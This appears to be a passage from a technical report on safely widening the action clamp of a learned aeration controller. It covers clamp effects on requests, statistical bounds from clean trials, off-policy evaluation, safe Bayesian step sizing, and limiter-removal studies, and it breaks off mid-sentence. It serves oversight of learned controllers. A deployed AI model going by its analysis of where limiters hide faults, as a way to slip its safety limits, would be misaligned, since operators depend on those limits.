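A biased simulator gives "no" in every column because the fault was in the policy from the start and the plant's own data don't support the pressure. Engineers can confirm the bias by comparing the basin's response to the small steps with the simulator's prediction. A real case may also have more than one cause, such as a probe that reads high in a basin that needs more air anyway.

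### The size of a request is not a forecast

Even if the checks show that the best point lies beyond the clamp, the size of the controller's requests is not a reliable measure of how far beyond, because in a feedback loop that size depends on the clamp itself.

Take a plant that sits 5 units below its target when left alone, and let each unit of correction u raise it by 1. The controller multiplies the error by −4:

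error = −5 + u

request = −4 × error

With no clamp, the correction equals the request, so u = −4 × (−5 + u), which gives u = 4. With a clamp at 1, the error stays at −4 and the controller requests 16. With a clamp at 2, the error is −3 and the request is 12. Both requests exceed the 4 that would be enough without a clamp, because the clamp keeps the error large. The request shrinks as the clamp widens.

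A more aggressive controller makes larger requests without settling much further out:

| Controller multiplies the error by | Request, clamp at 1 | Request, clamp at 2 | Settles without a clamp at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| −4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| −40 | 160 | 120 | 4.9 |

Two stages together do contain a forecast. Plot the request against the clamp width and draw a line through the two points, (1, 16) and (2, 12). The line falls by 4 for each unit of clamp, and it reaches the point where request and clamp are equal at 4, which is where the controller would settle. If the first stage has clamp c₁ and request r₁, and the line's slope is m, then

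settling point = (r₁ − m·c₁) / (1 − m).

The second stage can also be narrower, which gives the engineers a forecast without giving the controller any new authority. If they narrow the clamp from 1 to 0.5, the request rises to 18, and the line through (0.5, 18) and (1, 16) also gives a forecast of 4. However, this forecast is more sensitive to noise because the line has to be extended further beyond the measured points. An error of up to 1 in either direction in the request at clamp 2 puts the forecast between 3.5 and 4.75, while the same error at clamp 0.5 puts it between 3.1 and 6.

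The method also assumes that nothing else changed between the stages. If the plant's natural shortfall grew from 5 to 6, perhaps because winter came, the request at clamp 2 is 16 again, so the line is flat. The forecast is then 16, although the true settling point is 4.8. Engineers can reduce this risk by alternating the two clamp widths every few days and comparing only periods with a similar load.

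The forecast can be wrong even with perfect data if the plant is nonlinear. If each unit of correction beyond 2 raises the output by only half as much, both stages look exactly as before, but the controller settles at 5.3. Diminishing returns of this kind are common. A neural policy may also respond differently to small errors than to the large ones that occurred while its correction was clamped.

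The line also can't show whether the loop would settle. With a controller gain of 4, the loop would settle if the plant had a single lag. If the plant had five equal lags in series, the gain would exceed the stability limit of about 2.9, and the output would swing back and forth. The requests in the two clamped stages would be 16 and 12 in both cases.

A controller with integral action needs a different calculation because it adds up past errors and keeps pushing until the error is zero. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes how the sum keeps growing while such a controller stays at its limit, although the plant no longer responds. Control engineers call this windup. In the example, a controller that only adds up errors raises its request by 4 per time unit at clamp 1 and by 3 at clamp 2. After a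 day, the size of the request mostly reflects how long the controller has been at the limit. The growth rates are still useful because a line through them reaches zero at a clamp of 5, where this controller would settle.

Many industrial controllers limit windup by multiplying the difference between the executed action and the request by a constant ρ and feeding the result back into the integral term. At a steady limit, the request then exceeds the clamp by the integral gain times the size of the error, divided by ρ. With an integral gain of 1, a clamp at 1 and an error of 4, the request is 3 when ρ = 2 and 41 when ρ = 0.1. This difference comes entirely from ρ, so the larger request gives no additional information about the plant.

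A neural policy can have the same problem even though it has no explicit ρ setting to check. Recurrent networks carry memory from step to step, and some other policies take their own past actions as inputs. If the requests are larger at the end of a steady period than at the start, their average is not a settled value and the two-stage line doesn't apply.

### Why training behind a clamp leaves the distance arbitrary

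The controller discussed so far has a fixed rule, so its requests depend on the error in a definite way. But a policy trained behind the clamp may not have a meaningful rule for requests beyond the clamp's limits, because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe.

Many training algorithms use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the total future reward for a given state and action, and they nudge the policy towards actions that the critic scores higher. With the clamp at 1, requests of 2, 16 and 100 all execute as 1, so they lead to the same next state and reward. An accurate critic must therefore give them equal scores, which Markgraf and colleagues call a "flat-lining critic". Because the score has zero slope beyond the clamp, the policy gets no nudge there. If the policy has several outputs, it loses only the part of the signal perpendicular to the limit.

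A policy that starts beyond the upper clamp gets no signal to come back, even if the best action is well inside, so the pressure can be wrong in direction as well as size. Markgraf and colleagues show something close to this for one state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic and then updated the policy's action 50 times. The action reached the best safe value without the limiter, but when the limiter was treated as part of the environment, the action stayed outside the safe set and would not have been the best one even after correction.

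In full training runs, however, the same arrangement had no convergence problems in their four test tasks, and they point out that a real critic is never accurate enough to be perfectly flat. Policies that add random variation to their actions may also try some values inside the clamp and learn from those. The direction therefore still has some value despite aliasing, but the distance beyond the clamp could be almost anything.

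Building the clamp into the policy doesn't restore the signal. Lawrence and colleagues had the clamp inside their learned controller, and decisions at the limit contributed nothing to its updates. A squashing function such as tanh weakens the signal as its slope flattens. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) reports that 2% of the signal remains when the output is at 99% of its limit. In *Beyond Distributions* (2025), 46.4% of the raw samples from one trained policy lay where less than 5% of the signal remained. For such a policy, even the value before squashing, which engineers need to calculate f, measures distance poorly.

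The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the limiter intervenes, often the squared distance between the requested and executed actions. In tests with one training algorithm, Markgraf and colleagues found that the penalty significantly improved results for the pendulum and the quadrotor and slightly improved them for a building's energy system. It slightly worsened results on a navigation task in which the best route runs close to obstacles.

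The penalty changes how to interpret a log. If more air always earned more reward, the best request under the penalty would be exactly at the clamp, because a larger request would be penalized without delivering more air. The log would then show almost no pressure, whether the best operating point was slightly or far beyond the limit. A policy trained with a wide range in a good simulator and then frozen doesn't have this problem, because it learned the effects of larger actions before anyone added the clamp. Managers should find out which limits applied during training before they interpret the requests.

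### Policies that sit at their limits anyway

Reinforcement learning often produces policies that use mostly extreme actions, even when intermediate ones are available. Control engineers call this *bang-bang* control, and in some tasks it is the best strategy. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* includes a task where a cart must reach its target as fast as possible, so the best action is always full thrust in one direction or the other. On this task, a standard algorithm came within a few percent of the performance of a hand-calibrated bang-bang controller.

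Seyde and colleagues tested how common this is by restricting policies to the two extreme values of each action. Across four learning algorithms and a range of simulated robots, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as ordinary ones. The ordinary policies had mostly become bang-bang without the restriction. One exception was a cart balancing a pole, where the policy used extreme actions to swing the pole up and then nearly zero force to hold it there. The reward for that task penalizes large actions.

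In the derivation for free actions, the best action is at the limit in whichever direction helps, whether the advantage is slight or enormous. This is another reason to treat the direction of pressure as better evidence than its size.

He and colleagues found that a training setting can produce the same behavior. In policies trained to make a simulated body with 80 muscles walk, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. Without the random noise that training adds to the actions for exploration, the share was still 84%, because 82% of the policy's average commands were outside the permitted range.

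An "entropy bonus", a common addition to the reward that encourages varied actions, caused much of this. The usual version is calculated on the action before the limit is applied, so it widens the noise without keeping the average inside the range. With a smooth squashing function in place of the clip, 71% of commands were near a limit with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus, and 19% with a bonus calculated on the executed action. For another type of policy, which can only produce values inside the range, 15% of commands were near a limit, and it scored somewhat higher than the original.

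These simulations used three training runs per method, and the limits were those of the muscles, not clamps added for a trial. Still, policies that did the same task about equally well issued anywhere from 15% to 89% of their commands near a limit, so that share alone can't be evidence that a policy needs wider limits.

Training faults can also cause saturation. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) attributes saturation in a flight controller to aggressive exploration, caused partly by a learning rate that was too high. Smoothing the policy's actions over time prevented this. In *Stability-preserving automatic tuning of PID control with reinforcement learning* (2022), the likely cause was oversized inputs, which could drive the network's output to a limit and leave it there. The remedy was to rescale the inputs to each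 layer. At a plant, a sensor connected in the wrong units could do the same to a good policy.

A policy with one of these habits may have "no" in every column of the table of causes, as may a policy trained in a biased simulator. To tell them apart, engineers can run the policy in the simulator it was trained in. If the simulated reward is still rising at the clamp, the policy learned to press against it from the simulator's version of the plant. If the simulated reward is highest well inside the clamp, the training method put the requests at the limit. A histogram of the logged requests can also help. If the aeration policy was trained with a range of ±30%, its request for 13,000 cubic metres an hour may be the top of that range, and the histogram would show requests clustered there.

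### Shadow prices

Some conventional controllers calculate how much each limit affects the objective they optimise. *Model predictive control* chooses each move by using a model of the plant to solve an optimisation problem that includes the limits. The calculation also gives each limit a *shadow price*, which Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, define as the marginal change in the objective when the limit moves by one unit. A limit that doesn't restrict the solution has a shadow price of zero.

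In the earlier example, the plant sits 5 units below its target. If the cost is the error squared and the clamp is c, the best correction is c itself (up to 5), so the lowest possible cost is (5 − c)². The shadow price is the rate at which that cost falls as c grows, or 2 × (5 − c). It is 8 at a clamp of 1, 6 at a clamp of 2, and zero at 5. These values don't depend on how aggressive the controller is, but the requests did, ranging from 4 to 160 at a clamp of 1.

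The shadow price is accurate only for small changes. With the clamp at 1, it predicts that widening to 2 will save 8, but the actual saving is 7. For widening to 5, it predicts a saving of 32, but the actual saving is 16.

Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, used such prices at a refinery, where operators tighten limits during a disturbance and sometimes forget to restore them. They ranked seven active limits by price at one operating point and recommended moving three back to their documented values. They also recalculated the optimum with each of the three restored. Two prices matched the recalculated results and the third differed by about 7%, which supports using the prices for changes this small.

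The limits with the highest shadow prices on the list were not among the three, because they were already at their documented values and the method recommended keeping them. A shadow price measures how much the objective would improve if a limit were relaxed slightly. It doesn't account for what the limit protects, so even a high price doesn't show that a wider limit would be safe. The price also depends on the model's accuracy and the costs entered in the objective, so a biased model or a wrong objective can distort it just as it distorts a learned policy's requests.

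A learned policy has no shadow price, but the slope of its critic's score at the clamp may be a partial substitute, because it estimates the value of slightly more action. The critic has to be trained on executed actions, since the score of one trained on raw requests is flat beyond the clamp. It also needs examples of different actions in similar states. Most actions in the aeration log were at exactly 10,200, so the engineers would have to vary the airflow deliberately to get those examples. Even then, the slope only estimates the effect of changing one decision, while a wider clamp changes all of them.

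A more basic difference is that a predictive controller solves the problem again when its limits change, while a trained network keeps applying the rule it has. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that relaxing a limit can never worsen the best achievable result. The predictive controller benefits from this as far as its model is right, but the network can do worse. If a faulty policy requested 16 in the example whatever the error, its cost would be 16 at a clamp of 1, fall to zero at 5, and reach 121 at a clamp of 16.

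The closest equivalent of a shadow price for a learned policy is therefore the change in real running cost when the same policy operates at two clamp widths. Engineers can measure this at the current clamp and a narrower one. In the example, the cost is 20.25 at a clamp of 0.5 and 16 at a clamp of 1, so it falls by 8.5 per unit, close to the price of 8. The faulty policy would produce the same two costs, because it too sits at the limit at both widths. Engineers could tell the two policies apart by their requests, which would stay at 16 for the faulty policy but fall from 18 to 16 for the working controller as the clamp widened.

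## What a clean clamped trial proves and how far the next step may go

A clean month at ±2% is direct evidence that the policy and its clamp together can run the aeration basin without trouble. The managers want to know whether the same policy can do so at ±5%, but the policy with a wider clamp is a different controller. The month's log has thousands of decisions at the present upper limit of 10,200 cubic metres an hour and none at 10,500, the upper limit at ±5%.

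Ordinary statistics can quantify the claim about ±2%. The claim about ±5% also needs an assumption about how the plant changes between +2% and +5%, and the strength of that assumption determines how far the next step may go.

### The rule of three

Having no events in 30 days doesn't mean that the event rate is zero. If events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is e^(−λT). High rates make a clean trial unlikely, so an engineer can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, which people round to 3:

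95% upper bound on the event rate = 3/T

This is the *rule of three*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples in which inspectors found no defects, generalizes it by replacing the 3 with −ln(1 − C) for a confidence level C. That value is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

For the aeration basin, T is 30 days and the bound is 0.1 events a day. A system that averaged one event every ten days would still have a clean 30 days about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to one event a year, the managers would need three clean years.

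Counting decisions instead of days doesn't tighten the bound. Zero events in 8,640 decisions gives a bound of 0.035% per decision, but the policy makes 288 decisions a day, so the bound is still 0.1 events per day.

That figure applies to the policy and the clamp together. The policy's corrections reached the plant unaltered in 40% of decisions, or 12 days' worth. If only that time counts, the bound rises to 3/12. The month included no operating time with corrections beyond ±2%.

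| What the bound covers | Clean exposure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The policy and its ±2% clamp together | 30 days | 0.1 events a day |
| The policy's corrections inside the clamp | 12 days | 0.25 events a day |
| Corrections beyond ±2% | none | no bound |

A second month like this one would halve both of the numbers in the table and still give no bound for corrections beyond ±2%.

Even the 0.25 may be too favourable. A basin takes hours to respond to a change in air. If the free decisions came a few minutes at a time between long saturated spells, the clamp took over again before a bad correction could do any harm. The log records how long each free spell lasted, so an engineer could reasonably count only spells longer than the basin's response time.

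The rule also holds only if somebody would have noticed an event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives the same 3/n rule for n patients and recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the basin's alarms miss 20% of events, ASTM's correction divides the bound by 0.8, raising it from 0.1 to 0.125. ASTM also recommends putting genuine defects among the inspected items to check that the inspectors find them. The plant's engineers could run a similar check by feeding a false high ammonia reading only to the alarm system and seeing whether the alarm sounds.

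The bound applies to the future only while the process stays the same. A policy that is still learning becomes a slightly different policy with every update, so a clean month is a record of many policies, each tried only briefly.

### Why long runs at a clamp count for little

The derivation treated events as independent, but consecutive decisions in a plant are far from it. A wet spell can keep the requests above the clamp for two days, and the 576 decisions in those two days all come from one situation. If the basin's 18 days at the clamps came as ten separate runs, ASTM's formula for n trials without a failure, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives a bound of 26%. Up to about a quarter of such runs could therefore end in an event without contradicting the month's results. Treating the same 18 days as 5,184 independent decisions would give a bound of 0.06% per decision.

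Failures also tend to come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several causes. The conditions that make software fail may persist, as when an aircraft flies through worsening weather, or one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next more likely. Both could happen in an aeration basin, where storms last for days and some policies carry memory from one decision to the next.

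Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of a failure and the chance that a failure follows a failure. It shows how misleading a clean month can be. If a controller misbehaves in 10% of all decisions and each failure has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another, its bad spells last three and a half days on average, with about a month of good behaviour between them. The chance of a clean month is then about 34%. If the failures were independent, the chance of getting through a month's 8,640 decisions without one would be 0.9^8,640, which is practically zero.

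Salako and Zhao use *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor states only a few beliefs held before the trial, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target, and the method computes the lowest post-trial confidence consistent with them. A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), compares an assessor who assumes the tests are independent with one who doubts it. The two are nearly equally confident early in the trial. As clean tests accumulate, the first assessor approaches certainty, while the doubter's confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero.

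Clean tests can reduce confidence in a system. A very long clean run fits a highly reliable system, but it also fits one whose failures are rare and then go on for a long time, and a sceptical assessor can't tell which it is. Salako and Zhao even find cases where a few failures would leave an assessor more confident than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against long clusters. Assessors should therefore count runs, storms and weekends rather than decisions.

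### Running for longer and running wider

Companies that operate autonomous vehicles face a similar decision when they expand a test fleet. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much further operation a clean record can justify, which they call the *confidence horizon*. It depends on the record and on how confident the assessor was beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault.

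With 92% prior confidence, a clean period supports 95% confidence in five more periods of the same length. For the basin, 30 clean days would justify another 150 at ±2%. With 50% prior confidence, they would justify only a fifth of the clean period, or 6 more days. Most of the assurance therefore comes from what the engineers learned before the trial, for example through simulation and code review, and the trial adds a modest amount.

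This approach requires less evidence than the rule of three because it covers only a limited period of future operation. Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver. A claim about only the next few months needs far fewer miles.

But the calculation assumes that the vehicle stays the same and that future conditions have the same distribution as past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter. Running for more months at ±2% satisfies the assumption if the seasons are similar, and so does adding basins of the same design. Widening the clamp violates it because that changes the controller.

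Some methods use evidence from before a change to support claims about the system after it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work that uses earlier safe operation in this way, assuming that the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with two operating contexts for an autonomous vehicle. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new context and none in the old, confidence in the system was 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raised it only to about 0.899, and the gains were shrinking by then. Additional evidence from the new context increased confidence more than evidence from the old one.

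The new context in that example was also milder, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%, but nobody can assume that ±5% is milder than ±2%. The clean month can still raise the managers' confidence a little, because a policy with a gross fault might have caused trouble even within ±2%. More clean months within ±2% won't raise it much, however many there are.

### Estimating one policy from another's log

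Besides a count of events, the log has 8,640 records of what the basin did after each airflow, and an engineer might hope to calculate from them how the policy would do with a wider clamp. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) defines this kind of calculation, called off-policy evaluation, as estimating the value of a target policy from data collected under a different logging policy. Here the logging policy is the network with its ±2% clamp, and the target policy is the same network with a ±5% clamp.

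One method reweights the log. If the target policy would take an action three times as often as the logging policy did, each record of that action counts three times. The other main method fits a model to the recorded outcomes and uses it to predict the outcomes that the target policy's actions would have.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small example. A cautious maintenance crew replaces a machine at nine out of ten inspections, whatever its condition. The owner wants to evaluate a policy that keeps good machines and replaces worn ones. The calculation is possible because the crew's log contains both actions, but the estimate would rest on a small part of the log. Replacing good machines, which the new policy never does, makes up 85.8% of the log's weight. Replacing worn ones makes up only 4.2%, and each of those records has to count more than seven times.

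Both methods need *overlap*: the logging policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy would take in the same situation. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for continuous actions such as airflow, where the logging policy must have nonzero probability density wherever the target policy does. A clamp sets the logging policy's density to zero beyond its limits.

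When the policy requests 10,900, the ±2% controller always sends 10,200 and the ±5% controller always sends 10,500. The record of 10,200 therefore gets a weight of 0/1, or zero. An action of 10,500 would need a weight of 1/0, but no such action was recorded. A day's weight is the product of its decisions' weights, so one such decision reduces the whole day's weight to zero. Requests go beyond the clamp in about 60% of decisions, so hardly any days would be left in the calculation.

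More data would not fix this. According to *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Khan et al., 2026), no number of recorded runs can identify the reward for an action that the logging policy never takes. A fitted model will produce a number for 10,500, but the paper points out that the model's accuracy outside the logged actions is an assumption that cannot be checked against the log.

The clamp also leaves the engineers without data on the states the basin never reached. After some hours at +5%, the water would hold more oxygen and less ammonia, and the policy would base its next requests on those readings. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to learning from logged data, explains that reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary prediction, needs data on the combinations of state and action that a policy would reach. An operator who sets the airflow to 10,500 for five minutes a day supplies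 the missing action but not the states that would follow if it lasted for hours. The engineers can run the network on invented readings to see what it would request, but they don't know which readings would occur.

Two recent methods give valid results without full overlap. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) counts the target policy's reward only up to the first combination of state and action that the log doesn't cover. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound. For the aeration policy, the count would stop at the first request above the clamp, often within the first hour or so, so the bound would be valid but almost useless.

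Khan and colleagues instead calculate a range. Suppose each decision scores 1 if the basin then meets its ammonia limit and 0 if it doesn't, and the free decisions all scored 1. They contribute 40 points out of 100, and the saturated decisions could contribute anything from 0 to 60 under a wider clamp. The policy's score therefore lies between 40% and 100%, even before allowing for new states. To narrow the range, Khan and colleagues assume a limit on how much the average outcome can change between similar situations, then vary that limit to show how much the conclusion depends on it. The basin's managers need a similar assumption about how much the plant can change for each extra 1% of airflow.

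### The case for time at the edge

A defender of the clean month could fairly object that this undersells it, because the airflow sat at +2% for more than 17 days. If the policy had stayed between −0.5% and +0.5% all month, f would have been zero and the overlap with the policy's own behaviour perfect, but the engineers would know much less about how the basin behaves with extra air. The data at +2% are the most useful for judging a small step up to +3% because they are the closest to it.

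Research on safe tuning supports this objection. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes a program that tunes a drone's controller by trying only settings it classifies as safe. The most uncertain of those settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe region, so trying them is an efficient way to explore. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses the term *expanders* for settings whose measurement could enlarge the safe region.

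The objection is right about the plant, but a constant setpoint would have supplied the same data, so the doubts about the policy remain. Seventeen days at +2% are good evidence about whether the basin is safe at +3%, but they are weak evidence of whether the policy will behave sensibly when it can choose between +2% and +3%.

The evidence is also one-sided. The airflow spent only about ten hours at the lower clamp, so the case for a step downwards is much weaker. Time at a single airflow also shows the level of a safety measurement but not how it changes with airflow. To learn that, the engineers need to vary the airflow inside the clamp, for example with the randomised steps between +1% and +2% that they could use to test for a better operating point.

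### How far a measured margin reaches

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turns this kind of evidence into a limit on the next step. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sets out how it works. The user supplies a set of settings already known to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant*, which is an upper bound on how steeply the safety measurement can change from one setting to another. The algorithm measures at safe settings and builds a confidence interval around the measurement. It then adds a new setting to the safe set if the measurement would stay within its limit even at the steepest possible slope. In one dimension, the rule comes down to

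largest step = measured safety margin / largest possible slope.

For the aeration basin, the clean trial supplies the starting set, which is the range from −2% to +2%. Suppose the safety measurement is dissolved oxygen, with an upper limit of 3.0 milligrams per litre. (Water with too much oxygen flows back to an unaerated tank, where it stops other bacteria from removing nitrate.) At +2%, the highest credible value is 2.4 mg/L, which leaves a margin of 0.6. If each extra 1% of airflow can raise the oxygen by at most 0.1 mg/L, then

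0.6 / 0.1 = 6 percentage points,

and the upper clamp may go from +2% to at most +8%. The managers' plan to go to +5% uses half the margin. Going straight to +10% would need a margin of 0.8, which the basin doesn't have.

The margin has to be calculated from the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. If the probe could be reading 0.2 too low and the engineers haven't yet allowed for that, the margin is 0.4 and the largest step is 4 points. Any other limit that more air could violate needs its own margin and slope, and the next step can be no larger than the smallest result.

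The answer is just as sensitive to the slope:

| Largest slope (mg/L per 1% of airflow) | Largest step | Highest upper clamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 points | +14% |
| 0.1 | 6 points | +8% |
| 0.2 | 3 points | +5% |
| 0.6 | 1 point | +3% |

### Where the slope comes from

Nobody measures the largest possible slope directly. The small steps inside the clamp give only the average slope between +1% and +2%, and the plant may respond more steeply further out. This is a real danger in an aeration basin, where bacteria use up much of the extra oxygen while there is ammonia left. Once the ammonia is nearly gone, the oxygen stays in the water, and the reading can climb much faster for each 1% of air than the slope measured inside the clamp would suggest.

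The literature since SafeOpt is largely about this weakness. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) says that determining an upper bound on the slope "is not trivial" in practice. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) says that a cautious, worst-case constant chosen in advance is typically so large that it prevents any expansion, which is roughly the situation in the table's last row.

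Several methods replace the constant. The quadrotor study relied only on the confidence intervals of its statistical model. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses a bound on the function's *norm*, a single number for how large and irregular the function is. These methods still need an assumption about the function. The model's intervals are right only if the smoothness it assumes suits the plant, and the review notes that guarantees of this sort are often conservative and depend on a known or estimated norm bound. Plant engineers will probably find a slope in mg/L per 1% easier to argue about than a norm. They can get the slope from a process model and add a generous allowance for the point where the ammonia runs out.

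Other parts of the method have changed little. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), the algorithm still starts from a set of safe settings and tries only those in its current safe set. It still looks for settings that might give the best result or enlarge the set. It guarantees that every trial is safe with high probability, provided the assumptions hold.

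*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that the safe set in SafeOpt must never shrink, and that SafeOpt ensures this by combining each new confidence interval with the earlier ones. This common requirement suits a function that stays the same, but an aeration basin changes with the temperature and the sewage. A margin of 0.6 in July may be 0.3 in January, so the managers should measure the margin again each season and be willing to narrow the clamp.

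The original algorithm also expands in every direction, even those already known to be worse, whereas *Transductive Active Learning* proposes expanding only where the best setting might lie. In the basin, when the controller pressed against a clamp, it was almost always the upper one, so this approach would mean widening that clamp and leaving the lower one at −2%.

### Steady readings and moving ones

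The calculation of 6 points applies to steady states. It predicts the oxygen level after the airflow has stayed at +5% long enough for the basin to settle, but not how the policy and the basin will move together before that, or whether they will settle at all. They could enter a self-sustained oscillation even if the reading is acceptable at every constant airflow.

Measuring the peak oxygen level instead of the settled one would catch any oscillation already present in the clamped loop, because the peaks would reduce the measured margin. But a loop can be calm at one clamp width and start oscillating at the next, and a slope estimated from calm data would not predict that.

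Methods for moving systems have stricter conditions. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) explores only places that a system can safely reach and return from. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts from a *control-invariant* set, a region in which some controller can keep the system indefinitely, and uses a slope bound to expand from there. Both conditions apply to the basin. Under the existing rate clamp, the airflow takes 50 minutes to return from +5% to baseline, so if the sewage load drops suddenly, the oxygen will keep rising for part of that time. The engineers should subtract this rise from the margin before they divide by the slope, or loosen the rate clamp first.

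### Predict, widen a little and compare

Even when the margin allows a step, the managers are still guessing how the policy will behave. They can test the guess by writing down what they expect at the next width, giving the policy a little of the new room, and checking the result against those predictions. They must write the predictions before widening the limits, because afterwards it is easy to find an explanation for almost any log.

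For an upper clamp at +5% and a lower clamp still at −2%, the predictions might be:

| Quantity | Stage at ±2% | Prediction | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions at or beyond the upper clamp | 58.6% | 10% or less | above 20% |
| Decisions at or beyond the lower clamp | 1.4% | about the same | above 5% |
| Highest dissolved oxygen | 2.4 mg/L | 2.7 mg/L or less | above 2.7 mg/L |
| Regular swings between the limits | none | none | any |

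The 10% comes from the earlier Gaussian forecast, which should be pessimistic for a healthy loop. The engineers can check it by counting how many logged requests exceeded 10,500. If they have also estimated the settling point from two clamp widths and it lies beyond +5%, they should predict a much higher share. The 2.7 is the 2.4 measured at +2% plus 0.1 for each of three points. The table includes the lower clamp because a policy that overshoots with more room would start hitting it. All the stopping values except the 2.7 are matters of judgement.

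A short window limits the damage if the predictions are wrong. The managers could pick ten of twenty working days at random and widen the upper clamp between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. on those days, with an operator watching. They would leave it at +2% on the other ten and compare the same hours on both sets of days. The predictions should use the log for those hours, since f in the daytime may differ from the monthly 60%.

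The absence of events in these windows proves very little, because ten six-hour windows total only 2.5 days, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 events a day. The windows are useful for testing the engineers' predictions, which can fail even if no event occurs. If the engineers expected the policy's requests to reach the upper clamp in 10% of decisions and they reach it in 45%, the engineers have learnt something important about the loop in a fortnight or two, while the basin was still well within its limits.

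Short windows also miss slow effects. The oxygen level responds within minutes or hours, but the bacterial population takes weeks to adjust. A full stage at +5% has to follow the short windows, and its count of clean days restarts at zero.

The managers' response to a failed prediction should depend on which one failed. If only the share of time at the upper clamp is too high, they can hold the clamp at +5% for those hours while the engineers look for the cause. If the oxygen exceeds 2.7, the slope was steeper than the assumed maximum, and the calculation that allowed the step was wrong. The clamp should then go back to +2%, where the plant has a clean record. It should also go back to +2% if regular swings appear.

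By the standard Poisson calculation, one event in a 30-day stage raises the 95% upper bound on the event rate from 3/30 to 4.7/30 a day. The stage would have to run for 47 days in total, with no further events, to bring the bound back to 0.1 a day. The method of Bishop and colleagues is stricter, because a single mishap removes all the confidence built up before it.

If the full stage at +5% goes as predicted, the engineers measure the margin again and repeat the division. Widening the clamp to +10% adds five points, so the margin at +5% must be at least 0.5 mg/L, which means the highest credible oxygen level can be no more than 2.5 mg/L. If they measure 2.6 mg/L, the clamp can go only to +9%.

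## Experiments that remove the limiter

The managers of a real basin can only widen the clamp a little at a time and compare the results with their predictions. Researchers who work with simulated robots and small drones can remove the limiter entirely. They run a policy with the limiter on, then run the same policy on the same task with it off. If the results get much worse, the policy *depends* on its limiter, and the limiter was responsible for some of the performance in the first run.

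This *limiter-removal test* is trivial if the limiter never changes a request, because the runs with and without it are then identical. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) prove this in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* for a filter that keeps robots from colliding. A pass therefore applies only to the conditions tested, and it shows little if those conditions were easy.

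### How a safety filter differs from a clamp

Most of these experiments remove a *safety filter*, a limiter whose limits depend on the state of the plant. One filter that Gadipudi and colleagues use limits robots steered by velocity. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle in metres, minus a small safety margin. The robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 3h metres per second, so the limit is 1.5 m/s when h is 0.5 and 0.3 m/s when h is 0.1. A fixed clamp at 1 m/s would cut a harmless request for 1.4 m/s when h is 0.5 and allow a dangerous request for 0.8 m/s when h is 0.1.

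A filter therefore intervenes when its model predicts that the plant is heading for an unsafe state, whereas a clamp saturates whenever the policy requests a large correction. The aeration policy's 60% is not alarming by itself, but it would be alarming if a collision filter had to correct 60% of a robot's decisions.

A filter can also add actions that the policy didn't request. If a robot is coasting towards a wall and the policy requests no braking, some filters will brake anyway, so the policy can learn to leave the braking to the filter. It can't learn this with a clamp around a baseline, because the clamp only ever makes the policy's correction smaller. It can instead learn to request too much, for example by learning a gain that is right only after clipping.

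Removing a limiter is also a bigger change than the managers have in mind. They would widen the aeration policy's limits from ±2% to ±5%, while the experiments remove the limits entirely. The results show what a limiter can hide, but not how likely something is to go wrong at ±5%.

### Docking a spacecraft with and without a filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reported an early systematic study in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is the aerospace name for a limiter that monitors a controller and steps in when necessary. They trained 880 policies in 88 configurations, with ten random seeds for each. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the random choices during training, so ten seeds give ten different policies from the same configuration. They then tested every trained policy 100 times with the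 limiter and 100 times without it.

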